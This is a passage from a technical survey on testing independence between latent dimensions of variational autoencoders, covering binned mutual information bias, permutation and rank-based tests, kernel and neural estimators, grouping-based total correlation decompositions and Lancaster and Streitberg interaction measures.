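Even when two dimensions are independent, the counts fluctuate around 25 by chance. A cell with 30 points adds 0.0030 × ln(30/25), or 0.000547, to the estimate, while a cell with 20 points subtracts 0.0020 × ln(25/20), or 0.000446, so the two contributions don't cancel. If half of the 400 cells held 30 points and the other half held 20, the estimate would be 0.020 nats even though the dimensions are independent.

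Statisticians have an exact account of this for large samples. Marinescu and Balcau (2025), in *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence*, show that 2N times the binned estimate is the likelihood-ratio statistic, a standard measure of how poorly the independence assumption fits a table of counts. Under independence, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (B − 1)² degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the estimate is too high by about

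$$\frac{(B-1)^2}{2N}$$

which is 361/20,000, or 0.018 nats, for 20 cells and 10,000 points. By comparison, two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. At a correlation of 0.1 this is only 0.005 nats, less than a third of the bias. An estimate of 0.018 could therefore come from independent dimensions, and a researcher who took it at face value would infer a correlation of about 0.19.

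Subtracting the expected bias works only when the cells are reasonably full. Heller, Heller and colleagues (2013), in *Consistent distribution-free tests of association between univariate random variables*, sampled points from a mixture of two Gaussians with a mutual information of 0.178 nats. They used 15 cells per dimension and a standard bias correction, Miller–Madow. The corrected estimate averaged 0.185 with 1,000 points but 0.317 with 300 points, which is little more than one per cell.

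### Testing instead of estimating

A test compares the estimate with the values that independent dimensions would produce. The chi-square distribution with 361 degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of about 27, which is 0.0013 nats on the scale of the estimate. The bias is large, but the estimate varies little from sample to sample, so a small excess above the bias is detectable. At a correlation of 0.1 the average estimate is about 0.023, while estimates for independent dimensions exceed 0.0203 only 5% of the time.

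The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of cells. Each calculation uses 10,000 points, with equal numbers in each row and column of cells, and the chi-square approximation. Values are in nats.

| Cells per dimension | Average estimate if independent | 5% threshold | Average estimate at correlation 0.1 | Samples in which the test detects the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0021 | over 99% |
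| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0048 | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.0052 | 0.0087 | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.0181 | 0.0203 | 0.0229 | about 94% |

Coarse cells work better for this smooth, nearly linear dependence, because going from 5 cells to 20 recovers slightly more of the 0.005 nats but adds far more noise.

Marinescu and Balcau warn that the chi-square approximation is often poor below five points per cell, which rules out 50 cells per dimension with 10,000 points. They add that Pearson's older chi-square statistic, which sums (n_ij − e_ij)²/e_ij, usually works with sparser tables.

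A permutation test avoids the approximation. We shuffle the values of z₂ among the points and recompute the estimate. FactorVAE uses the same kind of shuffling to produce samples for its discriminator. Shuffling doesn't change the cells or the row and column totals, so the shuffled estimates have the same bias. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is the share of all 1,000 estimates, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

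A model with ten latent dimensions has 45 pairs of dimensions, so at the 5% level we would expect two or three false positives even if every pair were independent. Dividing the 5% level by 45 gives a threshold of about 0.0011, and a permutation test needs at least 899 shuffles per pair to reach it.

With enough points, a test will detect even a very small dependence, so a significant result does not mean that the dependence is large. The estimate minus its expected value under independence measures the size of the dependence. In the example, this is 0.023 − 0.018 = 0.005 nats, with a sampling error of about 0.002.

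### Choosing the cells

The number of cells can greatly change the estimate. Kannan and Tegnér (2014), in *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization*, consider N points with no repeated values. With one cell per variable, the estimate is zero. With cells so narrow that each holds at most one point, it is ln N, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 points, whatever the true value. They also prove that cutting every cell of one variable in half never lowers the estimate. They conclude that a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity. This is true if the cells can be arbitrarily narrow, but if the number of cells grows slowly enough with the sample size, the estimate converges to the true value.

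Too few cells can hide a strong dependence. For example, z₁ and z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated, so DIP-VAE's covariance penalty cannot detect their dependence. Cutting each variable at its median gives four cells of equal probability, because positive and negative values of z₁ are equally likely to give a large z₂, so the binned mutual information is zero. With four equally filled cells per variable, the outer two cells of z₁ correspond to the upper two cells of z₂, and the inner two to the lower two, which gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 20 cells per variable, each cell of z₁ corresponds to just two cells of z₂, which gives ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The value keeps growing with more cells because z₁ determines z₂ exactly.

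Researchers choose the positions of the cuts in two main ways.

**Equal-width cells** divide the range into intervals of the same length. One extreme value stretches the range and leaves most points in a few cells. With Gaussian dimensions, 10,000 points and 20 cells per dimension, the expected count in a corner cell of the grid is only about 0.0005. With counts this low, a permutation test is safer than the chi-square threshold.

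Do and Tran avoid stretching the range by fixing it at −4 to 4, which contains most latent values. When they varied the number of cells, their scores for how well latent dimensions match known factors changed, but the ranking of the models did not. If researchers instead fix the cell width, the result depends on the units. Using cells of width one, Kannan and Tegnér estimated the mutual information of a Gaussian pair as 0.79 nats, when the true value was 0.83. After they divided one variable by √2, which leaves the true value unchanged, the estimate fell to 0.67.

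**Equal-frequency cells** put the same number of points in every row and every column. The cuts then depend only on the ranks of the values, so stretching or bending either variable has no effect as long as the order stays the same. However, cells are wide where data are sparse and can average away structure there. On a mixture of three Gaussians, Kannan and Tegnér estimated the dependence at 0.19 nats using a 10 × 10 grid of this kind, while the numerically computed value was 0.45.

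One of their examples uses the wrong theoretical value. They report that ten equal-width cells per variable gave 0.21 nats for a heavy-tailed pair with a theoretical value of 0.79, and take this as severe underestimation. But their formula for the theoretical value multiplies by a parameter that only rescales one of the variables, and rescaling cannot change mutual information. Without that factor, the formula gives about 0.16, so the estimate was slightly too high.

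### Scanning many partitions

No single grid suits every kind of dependence, so statisticians have developed tests that combine many grids. Hoeffding's test from 1948 uses one 2 × 2 table for each data point, with both variables cut at that point. Heller, Heller and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables*, extend the idea to every m × m grid. They replace the values by their ranks, cut between neighbouring ranks, and score each grid by either the likelihood ratio or Pearson's statistic. The test statistic is either the sum of these scores or the largest of them.

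A median cut doesn't detect the dependence in the parabola, but a scan also includes a cut at z₁ = 1. No point to the right of that cut has z₂ below zero, so one cell of the table has clearly more points than expected under independence and another has fewer.

There are too many grids to list. With 30 points and m = 10, each variable can be cut in about 10 million ways, which gives about 10¹⁴ grids. Heller and colleagues sum over cells instead. Each cell is a rectangle of ranks, and 30 points allow only 216,225 rectangles. A rectangle's score depends on the points inside it, and a simple formula gives the number of grids that contain it as a cell. The algorithm multiplies each rectangle's score by that number and adds the results, which covers every m at once in a number of steps proportional to N⁴.

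This is practical for a few hundred points but not for 10,000, where N⁴ is 10¹⁶. For larger samples, they offer a faster version for 3 × 3 grids, which cuts only through observed points and needs about N² steps. The largest-score statistic has no such shortcut, so it is feasible only up to m = 4.

These tests are consistent: the probability of detecting a dependence approaches one as the sample size N grows. Heller and colleagues prove this for any pair of variables with at least one point where the joint density is continuous and differs from the product of the separate densities. The number of cells per variable, m, must either stay fixed or grow more slowly than √N. If m grows without limit but more slowly than √N, and the mutual information is finite, the average likelihood-ratio score over all grids, divided by N, converges to the true mutual information. The theorem describes behavior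 as N grows, so it does not determine which m is best for a given sample.

A poor choice of m can still waste much of the sample. In simulations, Heller and colleagues compared two groups of values, which is equivalent to testing whether a value depends on its group label. When the groups differed by one narrow spike, three cells were best. When they differed by many spikes, 34 cells were best, and a test with three cells had 58% less power than the optimal 88%. To avoid choosing a single m, they compute a p-value for each m and use the smallest as a new test statistic, with its own null distribution to account for the search. In three such simulations, this test had between 78.5% and 82.5% power, compared with 86% to 89.4% for the best m, which researchers would not know in practice.

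Using ranks also makes the null distribution depend only on the sample size, because every ordering of the ranks of z₂ relative to z₁ is equally likely under independence. Researchers can therefore simulate it once and use it for every pair of dimensions. An alternative, the maximal information coefficient, takes the largest normalised score over grids of different sizes, but its algorithm searches only a small fraction of those grids. Heller and colleagues found that the coefficient's power was typically low.

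### Why cells run out in higher dimensions

Estimating total correlation by binning requires a grid over all latent dimensions at once. With 20 cells per dimension, two dimensions need 400 cells and ten need about 10¹³. At ten dimensions, 10,000 points from independent variables would almost certainly all fall in different cells. The estimated joint entropy would be ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and the separate entropies would add up to 10 ln 20, or 30.0 nats. The estimated total correlation would be 20.7 nats, although the true value is zero. Shuffling the values within each column gives almost exactly the same number, so a permutation test cannot help.

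Guarantees for finite samples weaken in the same way. One test statistic sums the absolute differences between the observed share of points in each cell and the product of its row and column shares. Berrahou and Douge (2012), in *Bahadur efficiency of nonparametric test for independence based on L1-error*, quote an earlier bound on the probability that this sum is large under independence. The bound contains a factor of 2 to the power of the number of cells. With 400 cells and 10,000 points, it guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5% only if the threshold is at least about 0.36. At a correlation of 0.1, the joint distribution differs from the product of the marginals by only about 0.06 on this scale, so a test based on the bound would almost never detect the correlation, which the likelihood-ratio test detects 94% of the time.

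Sampling from the encoder's distributions instead of counting cells also has problems. When Do and Tran added latent dimensions to a β-VAE, quantities computed for single dimensions stayed stable, but those involving the joint distribution became unreliable at 15 to 20 dimensions. Some estimates of conditional mutual information were negative, although the true value cannot be.

For these reasons, researchers usually apply binning to pairs of dimensions. This misses any dependence that appears only among three or more dimensions together, such as when position and size jointly determine the disc's colour.

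### Fitting a Gaussian

The cheapest alternative replaces the latent distribution by a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix, so its total correlation has a closed form:

$$TC_{\text{Gauss}}(z)=\frac12\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln\Sigma_{jj}-\ln\det\Sigma\Big)$$

For two dimensions, this reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²). With ten dimensions and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the formula gives 0.153 nats. It uses only the 45 pairwise correlations, so for independent Gaussian dimensions and a sample of 10,000, the estimate's bias is about 45/20,000, or 0.002 nats. Counting cells in the same data would add more than 20 nats of error to the estimate.

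However, the formula uses only correlations, so it gives zero for the parabola. When each dimension on its own is Gaussian, the fitted value can't exceed the true total correlation, because a Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with its covariance. In that case, a high value is good evidence of dependence. A low value shows only that the dimensions are nearly uncorrelated, which DIP-VAE trains its latent dimensions to be.

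### Kernel and distance measures

Kernel and distance measures detect nonlinear dependence without cells. Distance covariance compares the joint characteristic function of two variables (the Fourier transform of their distribution) with the product of the separate ones. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, compares similarities between points in one variable with similarities in the other. Heller and colleagues note that distance covariance is a kernel test with a particular kernel. Both measures use pairs of points, so 10,000 points require about 50 million comparisons for each variable. The null distribution depends on the separate distributions of the two variables, so each pair of variables needs its own set of shuffles unless ranks replace the values. The results are not in nats and cannot be compared directly with a mutual information or a KL penalty. Versions for many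 variables also exist.

Another approach estimates the densities with smooth kernels and measures the gap between the joint density and the product of the variables' separate densities. *A nonparametric test of independence based on L1-error* (Berrahou and Douge, 2021) integrates the absolute difference between the two. With 50 points, its test had at least as much power as a kernel test and HHG, an earlier test by Heller's group, on shapes such as a parabola, a pair of parabolas and a W.

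Smoothing needs a bandwidth, which plays much the same role as cell width. Their theory requires the bandwidth h to shrink slowly enough that n·h^(3d) goes to infinity, where n is the number of points and d the total number of dimensions. For 10,000 points, the limiting rate n^(−1/(3d)) is 0.22 with two dimensions and 0.74 with ten, so in ten dimensions the smoothing can hardly become finer as the sample grows. Kannan and Tegnér make a similar point about nearest-neighbour estimators, whose results depend on the number of neighbours.

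### Mixture models and neural estimators

Some recent studies fit a flexible model to each pair of dimensions instead of counting samples in cells. Van den Bussche, Deger and colleagues (2026), in *pop-cosmos*, trained a β-VAE with five latent dimensions on 90,000 simulated galaxy spectra. They avoided binning because its results depend on the choice of cells. Instead, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each pair, chose the number of Gaussians by testing the fit on held-out data, and averaged the log density ratio over 100,000 samples from the fitted mixture. They estimated the uncertainty by repeating this on 100 resampled data sets, and it was below 0.001 nats.

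They report that every pair of latent dimensions shared less than 0.15 nats of mutual information, and describe the dimensions as independent. That limit is loose, because a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.51 shares 0.15 nats, and with samples this large any of the tests above would reject independence for such a pair. Their other criterion, which requires the dimensions to share less information with one another than with the galaxy properties they represent, is more useful for interpretation.

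Neural estimators train a network to approximate the density ratio p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)). The best known is MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, which takes both variables as input and learns from real and re-paired samples, much like FactorVAE's discriminator. Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, attribute MINE's instability to the re-pairing. They instead write the ratio as a sum of products, each with one function of x and one of y. Separate networks learn the two sets of functions without re-pairing samples.

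Hu and Príncipe tested their estimator and MINE on an autoencoder that compressed a two-dimensional toy data set into a single feature y, to which they added Gaussian noise with variance 10⁻⁴. The noisy feature depends on the input only through y, so it has the same mutual information with the input as with y. MINE gave 2.84 nats for the input and 3.17 for y. If y were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true value for both would be about 3.19, which suggests that MINE was less accurate for the input, the more complicated variable. Hu and Príncipe's estimator gave 28.57 for the input and 28.68 for y, but on a scale where independence corresponds to 1, so the sizes are not comparable with MINE's.

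### Networks without noise

Without the added noise, neither number would be meaningful. If a network computes a continuous feature y exactly from x, their mutual information is infinite because x determines y to unlimited precision. Any finite estimate reflects the limits of the estimator, just as the binned value for the parabola reflects the number of cells. Hu and Príncipe found that the estimated dependence between a noiseless network's input and output kept rising without bound during training. Adding random numbers to the network's input did not help, but adding noise to the feature gave finite values, even at a variance of 10⁻⁷.

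The size of the noise then largely determines the measured dependence. On the toy data, Hu and Príncipe's measure of dependence between the input and the noisy feature was 1.85 at a noise variance of 0.1, 28.8 at 10⁻⁴ and 520 at 10⁻⁷. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, it was 28.9 at 10⁻⁴, although the data are far more complex. The two values at 10⁻⁴ agree because, for a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise with a small standard deviation σ, the measure is roughly 1/(2σ√π), which is 28.2 at σ = 0.01. The measure mostly reflects how many distinguishable levels fit into the feature's range.

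A VAE's encoder adds noise to every latent dimension, so the mutual information between the image and a sampled latent vector is finite. The encoder's means and the features of an ordinary autoencoder have no added noise, so their mutual information with the image can be infinite. The mutual information between two continuous features is also infinite if one is an exact function of the other, but an estimate that uses 20 cells per dimension cannot exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

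## Testing independence between groups of latent dimensions

Binning pairs of latent dimensions misses rules like the one that set the disc's colour from its position and size. The simplest version of that rule is the exclusive-or. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent fair bits, and let z₃ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The triples 000, 011, 101 and 110 each occur with probability 1/4. Every pair is independent, as with the colour rule, but the total correlation is one bit.

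Continuous latent dimensions can behave the same way. Let z₁, z₂ and g be independent standard Gaussians, and let z₃ equal |g| when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and −|g| otherwise. Each dimension then matches the VAE's prior, every pair is independent, and the covariance matrix is the identity, so DIP-VAE's covariance penalty is zero. The total correlation is still one bit, or 0.69 nats. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013) used this principle to build test data in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*.

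### Groupings and their number

A grouping divides the latent dimensions into blocks. A distribution factorises over a grouping when the joint probability is the product of the blocks' probabilities. Three dimensions have five groupings: (123), (12)(3), (13)(2), (23)(1) and (1)(2)(3). A distribution q factorises over (12)(3) when q(z₁, z₂, z₃) = q(z₁, z₂)q(z₃), which leaves z₁ and z₂ free to depend on each other. Every distribution factorises over (123), and the exclusive-or triple factorises over no other grouping. In *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a version of this triple to show that making z₃ independent of z₁ and of z₂ separately does not make it independent of the pair (z₁, z₂).

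Ten dimensions can be split into two blocks in 511 ways, compared with 45 pairs of dimensions. Each of the other nine dimensions is either in the same block as dimension 1 or in the second block, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. One of these is excluded because it leaves the second block empty.

For groupings with any number of blocks, let B_n be the number for n dimensions. When we add one more dimension, its block leaves some k of the other n dimensions outside. We can choose those k in C(n, k) ways and group them in B_k ways, so

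$$B_{n+1}=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}B_k,\qquad B_0=1$$

The Bell numbers count the ways to partition a set of latent dimensions into groups. For one to ten dimensions they are 1, 2, 5, 15, 52, 203, 877, 4,140, 21,147 and 115,975. For 20 dimensions the number exceeds 5 × 10¹³.

### Where the dependence sits

Total correlation splits into dependence between blocks and dependence within them. Write z_g for the dimensions in block g, and multiply and divide inside the logarithm by the product of the blocks' distributions:

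$$\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}=\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_g q(z_g)}+\sum_g\log\frac{q(z_g)}{\prod_{j\in g}q(z_j)}$$

Averaging over q(z) gives

$$TC(z)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_g q(z_g)\Big)}_{\text{between blocks}}+\underbrace{\sum_g TC(z_g)}_{\text{within blocks}}$$

Suppose a model copies the disc's position into z₁ and z₂, with a correlation of 0.8, and its size into z₃ and z₄, with a correlation of 0.6. All four dimensions are Gaussian, and position and size are independent. The position pair shares 0.51 nats and the size pair 0.22, so the total correlation is 0.73 nats. Different groupings divide it differently:

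| Grouping | Between blocks (nats) | Within blocks (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (12)(34) | 0 | 0.73 |
| (12)(3)(4) | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| (13)(24) | 0.73 | 0 |
| (1)(2)(3)(4) | 0.73 | 0 |

The value for (12)(34) is zero, so all the dependence lies inside the two blocks. This is acceptable if a factor may occupy several dimensions, as the definition by Higgins, Amos and colleagues allows. For the exclusive-or triple, the blocks share the whole bit of dependence in every two-block grouping, so no dimension is independent of the other two.

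The same formula yields a chain that adds one dimension at a time. Put the first i − 1 dimensions in one block and dimension i in another. A single dimension has no dependence within itself, so TC(z₁, …, z_i) equals TC(z₁, …, z_{i−1}) plus the mutual information between the two blocks. Repeating the step gives

$$TC(z)=\sum_{i=2}^{d} I(z_1,\dots,z_{i-1};\,z_i)$$

Every term is zero or positive, so ten dimensions are jointly independent exactly when all nine terms are zero, and nine well-chosen splits are enough to check this. For the exclusive-or triple, the terms are 0 and 1 bit. For the four-dimensional example, they are 0.51, 0 and 0.22 nats, and the positive terms appear when the second copy of a factor is added. The terms depend on the order of the dimensions, so if z₂ comes before z₁, the 0.51 nats appear when z₁ is added. A large term therefore shows that a dimension overlaps with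 the earlier ones, but not which copy could be removed.

Jeong and Song (2019), in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, based a training method on this chain. In a VAE the noise in different dimensions is independent for any one image, so

$$I(x;z_1,\dots,z_i)=I(x;z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})+I(x;z_i)-I(z_1,\dots,z_{i-1};z_i)$$

Each of the two copies of position in the example carries 0.80 nats about the image. Together they carry 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10 nats, because the overlap counts only once. Jeong and Song start training with a heavy KL weight on every dimension, which keeps the dimensions nearly unused, and then lower the weight for one dimension at a time. A newly opened dimension is most useful if it encodes something the earlier ones lack. The method needs no discriminator or density estimate, but it does not guarantee independence, because a new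 dimension can add information and still overlap with the others. On dSprites, it scored about as well as FactorVAE on Kim and Mnih's measure. With an added discrete variable for the three shapes, it scored about 10 points higher than FactorVAE.

### Penalising dependence between blocks

The penalty on total correlation weights dependence between blocks and dependence within blocks equally. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2018) weights the two separately, with β for dependence between blocks and γ for dependence within them. When β and γ are equal, the objective reduces to that of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE.

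For MNIST's handwritten digits, they used a ten-valued discrete variable for the digit and a block of ten continuous dimensions for writing style. With γ fixed at 3, raising β made the discrete variable capture the digit's identity better relative to the continuous dimensions. They also removed some combinations, such as thick sevens, from the training data, and the retrained model could still reconstruct them.

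For a collection of newsgroup messages, they reversed the weights. The model had two blocks of 25 topics, with β = 0.1 and γ = 4, so topics could correlate across blocks but not within a block. It learned correlated topics such as religion and Middle Eastern politics, whereas a plain VAE learned no significant correlations. Only 11 of the 50 topics carried much information about the messages.

The separate weights did not help on dSprites. Over ten runs, the model, a plain VAE and a β-VAE each averaged 0.63 on Kim and Mnih's score, and β-TCVAE averaged 0.62. Esmaeili and colleagues note that the three shapes can differ by only a few pixels, which makes them hard for a discrete variable to separate.

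Li and colleagues do not penalize dependence within blocks at all. Their partially disentangled VAE, PDisVAE, subtracts β times the dependence between blocks from the plain VAE objective. This penalty is the total correlation when each block has one dimension, and it is always zero when there is only one block, which makes the model a plain VAE.

The first experiment used 2,000 points generated from six latent variables in three independent pairs, with strong dependence inside each pair, and mapped linearly to 20 noisy observed variables. Every method reconstructed the observations about equally well, with an R² near 0.97, but PDisVAE recovered the latent variables best, followed by β-TCVAE. When the true latent variables were all independent, PDisVAE and β-TCVAE did equally well.

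A harder test used 805 images of a white square. The square's position could be anywhere except in two triangular regions, so its horizontal and vertical coordinates were dependent. Its size was independent of its position. Each model had four latent dimensions, which PDisVAE divided into two blocks of two. ISA-VAE, an earlier method, builds the blocks into the prior instead of using a penalty.

| Model | Dependence between blocks | R² for the true latent variables | Mutual information gap |
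|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ISA-VAE | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| PDisVAE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

PDisVAE has the best scores, but it explains only about half of the variance in the true latent variables. Its blocks also remain clearly dependent, about as dependent as ISA-VAE's, although ISA-VAE recovered the latent variables much less well. Li and colleagues chose the number and size of the blocks to suit the known factors, which would not be possible for most real data.

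On CelebA, Li and colleagues divided 12 latent dimensions into 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 blocks and compared the results. With 12 blocks, one dimension represented background colour and could produce only a single curve of colours. With six or four blocks, several dimensions together represented background colour and covered a wider range. Li and colleagues judged this by looking at the generated images, and acknowledge that they cannot prove that a block represents only background colour.

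They also used recordings of electrical activity across a mouse's cortex. The reconstruction error was 0.049 with 12 dimensions in six pairs and 0.059 with six independent dimensions, so they concluded that each block needed two dimensions. But the error with 12 dimensions was similar however the dimensions were grouped, so the comparison shows that six were too few and does not support pairs in particular.

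Li and colleagues also changed how the model estimates q(z) from a batch. Chen and colleagues' unbiased variant gives one of the other images in the batch a smaller weight than the rest, while Li and colleagues weight all the others equally. They prove that their weights vary less, but the reduction in variance is tiny, about 0.5% for 2,000 points and batches of 128. Esmaeili and colleagues had already used the same formula in 2018.

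### Choosing a grouping

Researchers cannot choose the grouping by minimising the dependence between blocks, because that dependence is zero for any data when all the dimensions share one block. Merging blocks a and b lowers it by I(z_a; z_b), which is never negative. Minimising the dependence within blocks also fails because, as Lawrence and Otero-León (2026) point out in *The Double Entropy Fit Index (DEFI)*, that dependence is zero when every dimension has its own block. Any usable criterion therefore needs a penalty on complexity. Lawrence and Otero-León penalise the number of blocks, uneven block sizes and very small blocks. Their method recovered the exact grouping in 97.2% of their simulated cases, compared with 45.8% for an earlier entropy-based index.

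Bayesian comparison supplies such a penalty without hand-picked weights. Marrelec and Giron (2020), in *Automated extraction of mutual independence patterns using Bayesian comparison of partition models*, compute the probability of each grouping given the data, averaging over all the parameter values that the grouping allows. A grouping with larger blocks has more parameters and spreads its predictions over more possible data sets, so it scores lower unless the data need the extra freedom. For N Gaussian samples and large N, the log probability of a grouping is, up to a constant and smaller terms,

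$$-N\cdot TC_{\text{between}}-\frac{m}{2}\ln N$$

Here m is the number of free variances and covariances, and TC_between is the Gaussian estimate of the dependence between blocks.

With ten dimensions and 10,000 samples, a single block has 55 parameters and two blocks of five have 30, so splitting reduces the penalty by 25 × ½ ln 10,000 = 115 nats, or 0.0115 nats per sample. The split is preferred if the estimated dependence between the two halves is below 0.0115 nats. Ten separate dimensions have ten parameters and are preferred to the single block if the estimated total correlation is below 0.0207 nats. When the dimensions are independent, that estimate is only about 0.002 nats, so a single block is no longer always preferred.

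Marrelec and Giron tested the method on six simulated variables, which have 203 possible groupings. The true grouping usually ranked among the most probable, but the results were less certain when it had many blocks. Fully independent dimensions are therefore the hardest case to confirm. Marrelec and Giron also analysed six blood measurements from children of HIV-positive mothers. The method gave a probability of 0.85 to a grouping that separates the platelet count from the other five measurements, and 0.13 to one that also splits those five into two blocks.

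Ten latent dimensions can be grouped in 115,975 ways, which is few enough to score every grouping. Marrelec and Giron worked with recordings from 82 brain regions, which can be grouped in about 6 × 10⁸⁹ ways, so they had to sample groupings instead. Their simplest sampling methods ended at different groupings when started from different points.

The Gaussian formula uses only covariances, so it would treat the continuous exclusive-or triple as three independent dimensions. The version for discrete variables can detect the dependence if the cells are coarse. With 10,000 samples and two cells per dimension, a single block has 7 parameters and three separate dimensions have 3, so the single block's penalty is about 18 nats larger. Modeling the dependence raises the log-likelihood by 0.69 nats per sample, or about 6,900 nats in total, so the method would choose the single block. With 20 cells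 per dimension, the parameter counts are 7,999 and 57, the single block's penalty is about 36,600 nats larger, and the method would choose separate dimensions.

### Lancaster and Streitberg interactions

Total correlation is positive whenever any dimensions depend on one another, even if most are independent of the rest. Interaction measures look for dependence that no grouping can divide. They add and subtract the products of block distributions so that the sum is zero whenever the distribution factorises. Lancaster's measure for three variables is

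$$P_{123}-P_1P_{23}-P_2P_{13}-P_3P_{12}+2P_1P_2P_3$$

If z₁ is independent of the other two, then P₁₂₃ = P₁P₂₃, P₁₂ = P₁P₂ and P₁₃ = P₁P₃, and the terms of the measure cancel to zero. For the exclusive-or, the value at the triple 000 is 1/4 − 3/8 + 1/4 = 1/8, and at 001, which never occurs, it is 0 − 3/8 + 1/4 = −1/8. The measure is not zero, so it detects the dependence.

With four or more variables, Lancaster's measure includes only groupings in which at most one block has more than one variable. That omits (12)(34), (13)(24) and (14)(23). If the distribution factorises over (12)(34), the measure equals (P₁₂ − P₁P₂)(P₃₄ − P₃P₄), which is not zero when both pairs are dependent. It would therefore report a four-way interaction for the model that copies position and size into two dimensions each. Streitberg corrected this by summing over every grouping π, where |π| is the number of blocks:

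$$\Delta_S P=\sum_{\pi}(-1)^{|\pi|-1}(|\pi|-1)!\;P_\pi$$

Groupings with one, two, three and four blocks have coefficients 1, −1, 2 and −6. The two measures are identical for two or three variables. For four, they compare as follows with the simple difference between the joint distribution and the product of the four separate ones:

| How the distribution factorises | Joint minus product | Lancaster | Streitberg |
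|---|---|---|---|
| (1)(2)(3)(4) | zero | zero | zero |
| (1)(234), with z₂, z₃, z₄ dependent | not zero | zero | zero |
| (12)(34), with both pairs dependent | not zero | not zero | zero |
| Only as (1234) | not zero | usually not zero | usually not zero |

Lancaster's measure can be zero even when the distribution does not factorise. Sejdinovic and colleagues give an example with three bits, in which 000 and 111 each have probability 0.2 and the other six triples each have probability 0.1. The measure is zero, yet every pair of bits is dependent.

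*On Symmetric Partition Lattices and Probability Interactions* (Guella, 2026) extends both measures to a general family. Each measure in the family is based on a collection of groupings in which splitting any block of a grouping gives another grouping in the collection. The same rule then gives coefficients for a measure that is zero whenever the distribution factorises over one of these groupings. One series of these measures runs from the difference between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals to Lancaster's measure. If one measure in the series is zero, so are all the later ones.

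Guella also proves that the false zeros are widespread. For example, if the first of three or more fair bits is slightly correlated with each of the others, and the others are independent of one another, the distribution does not factorise, but both Lancaster's and Streitberg's measures are zero. A pairwise test would find this dependence but misses the exclusive-or, so the two kinds of test complement each other. By contrast, Guella shows that for Gaussian distributions, each measure is zero exactly when the distribution factorises over a grouping in that measure's collection.

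### Kernel tests and their cost

Kernel tests estimate these measures from similarities between samples, as HSIC does for two variables. For each dimension, we centre the similarity matrix by subtracting its row and column averages. Lancaster's statistic multiplies the centred similarities across dimensions and averages over all pairs of samples. If bits are written as +1 and −1 and the similarity of two values is their product, the statistic is approximately the square of the average of z₁z₂z₃. In the exclusive-or triple, z₁z₂z₃ is always 1, so the statistic is 1, whereas for independent bits it is about 1/n with n samples. For continuous dimensions, researchers usually choose a Gaussian kernel, which can detect any non-zero interaction given enough samples.

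Liu, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions*, extended the tests beyond three variables. To conclude that a distribution does not factorise, their Streitberg test must reject every split into two blocks, because a distribution that factorises into more blocks also factorises into two. For each split, they keep the samples of one block in place, shuffle those of the other, and recompute the statistic. The rejected splits also help show how the variables are grouped. Four variables can be split in seven ways, and with enough data the test rejects six of these splits if the true grouping is (1)(234), but only four if it is (1)(2)(34).

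In an experiment with five Gaussian variables, both the Lancaster and Streitberg tests detected the factorisation when one variable was independent of the other four. When the variables formed independent blocks of two and three, only the Streitberg test detected the factorisation. dHSIC, a standard kernel test of joint independence, correctly rejected joint independence in both cases, but it does not reveal the blocks.

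In another experiment, four variables were uniform between 0 and 4 and the fifth was their sum modulo 4, so any four of the five are independent but all five together are not. The Lancaster and Streitberg statistics detected this dependence reliably with 80 samples, while dHSIC needed about 1,000 to do as well.

The computation for Lancaster's statistic grows with the number of dimensions times the square of the number of samples, so ten dimensions and 10,000 samples take about a billion multiplications. Streitberg's statistic takes far more computation. Centring removes every grouping that contains a single-dimension block, but ten dimensions still have 17,722 other groupings, and the statistic has a term for each pair of them, about 314 million in all. A full test would also need separate shuffles for each of the 511 ways to split the dimensions into two groups.

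Testing only the 120 triples of ten dimensions takes less computation, and Lancaster's measure already includes every grouping of three variables. With the same correction for multiple tests as for pairs, each split needs at least 2,399 shuffles. This would find an exclusive-or among three latent dimensions but miss a dependence like the one among Liu and colleagues' five variables, where every set of four is independent.

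## Whether low dependence goes with disentanglement in trained models

A test of independence requires only a model's latent vectors. To learn whether low dependence means that the model has separated the true factors, researchers train models on images whose factor values are all known, score each model against those values, and compare the scores with the measured dependence.

### Scoring a model against known factors

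To compute their score, Kim and Mnih hold one factor fixed and find the latent dimension that varies least. Most other scores start from a table with a row for each factor and a column for each latent dimension. Each entry measures how much the dimension reveals about the factor, and the scores differ in how they reduce the table to one number.

Chen and colleagues use mutual information for the entries. For each factor, they take the dimension with the most information about it, subtract the second-highest entry, and divide by the factor's entropy. The average over the K factors is the mutual information gap, or MIG:

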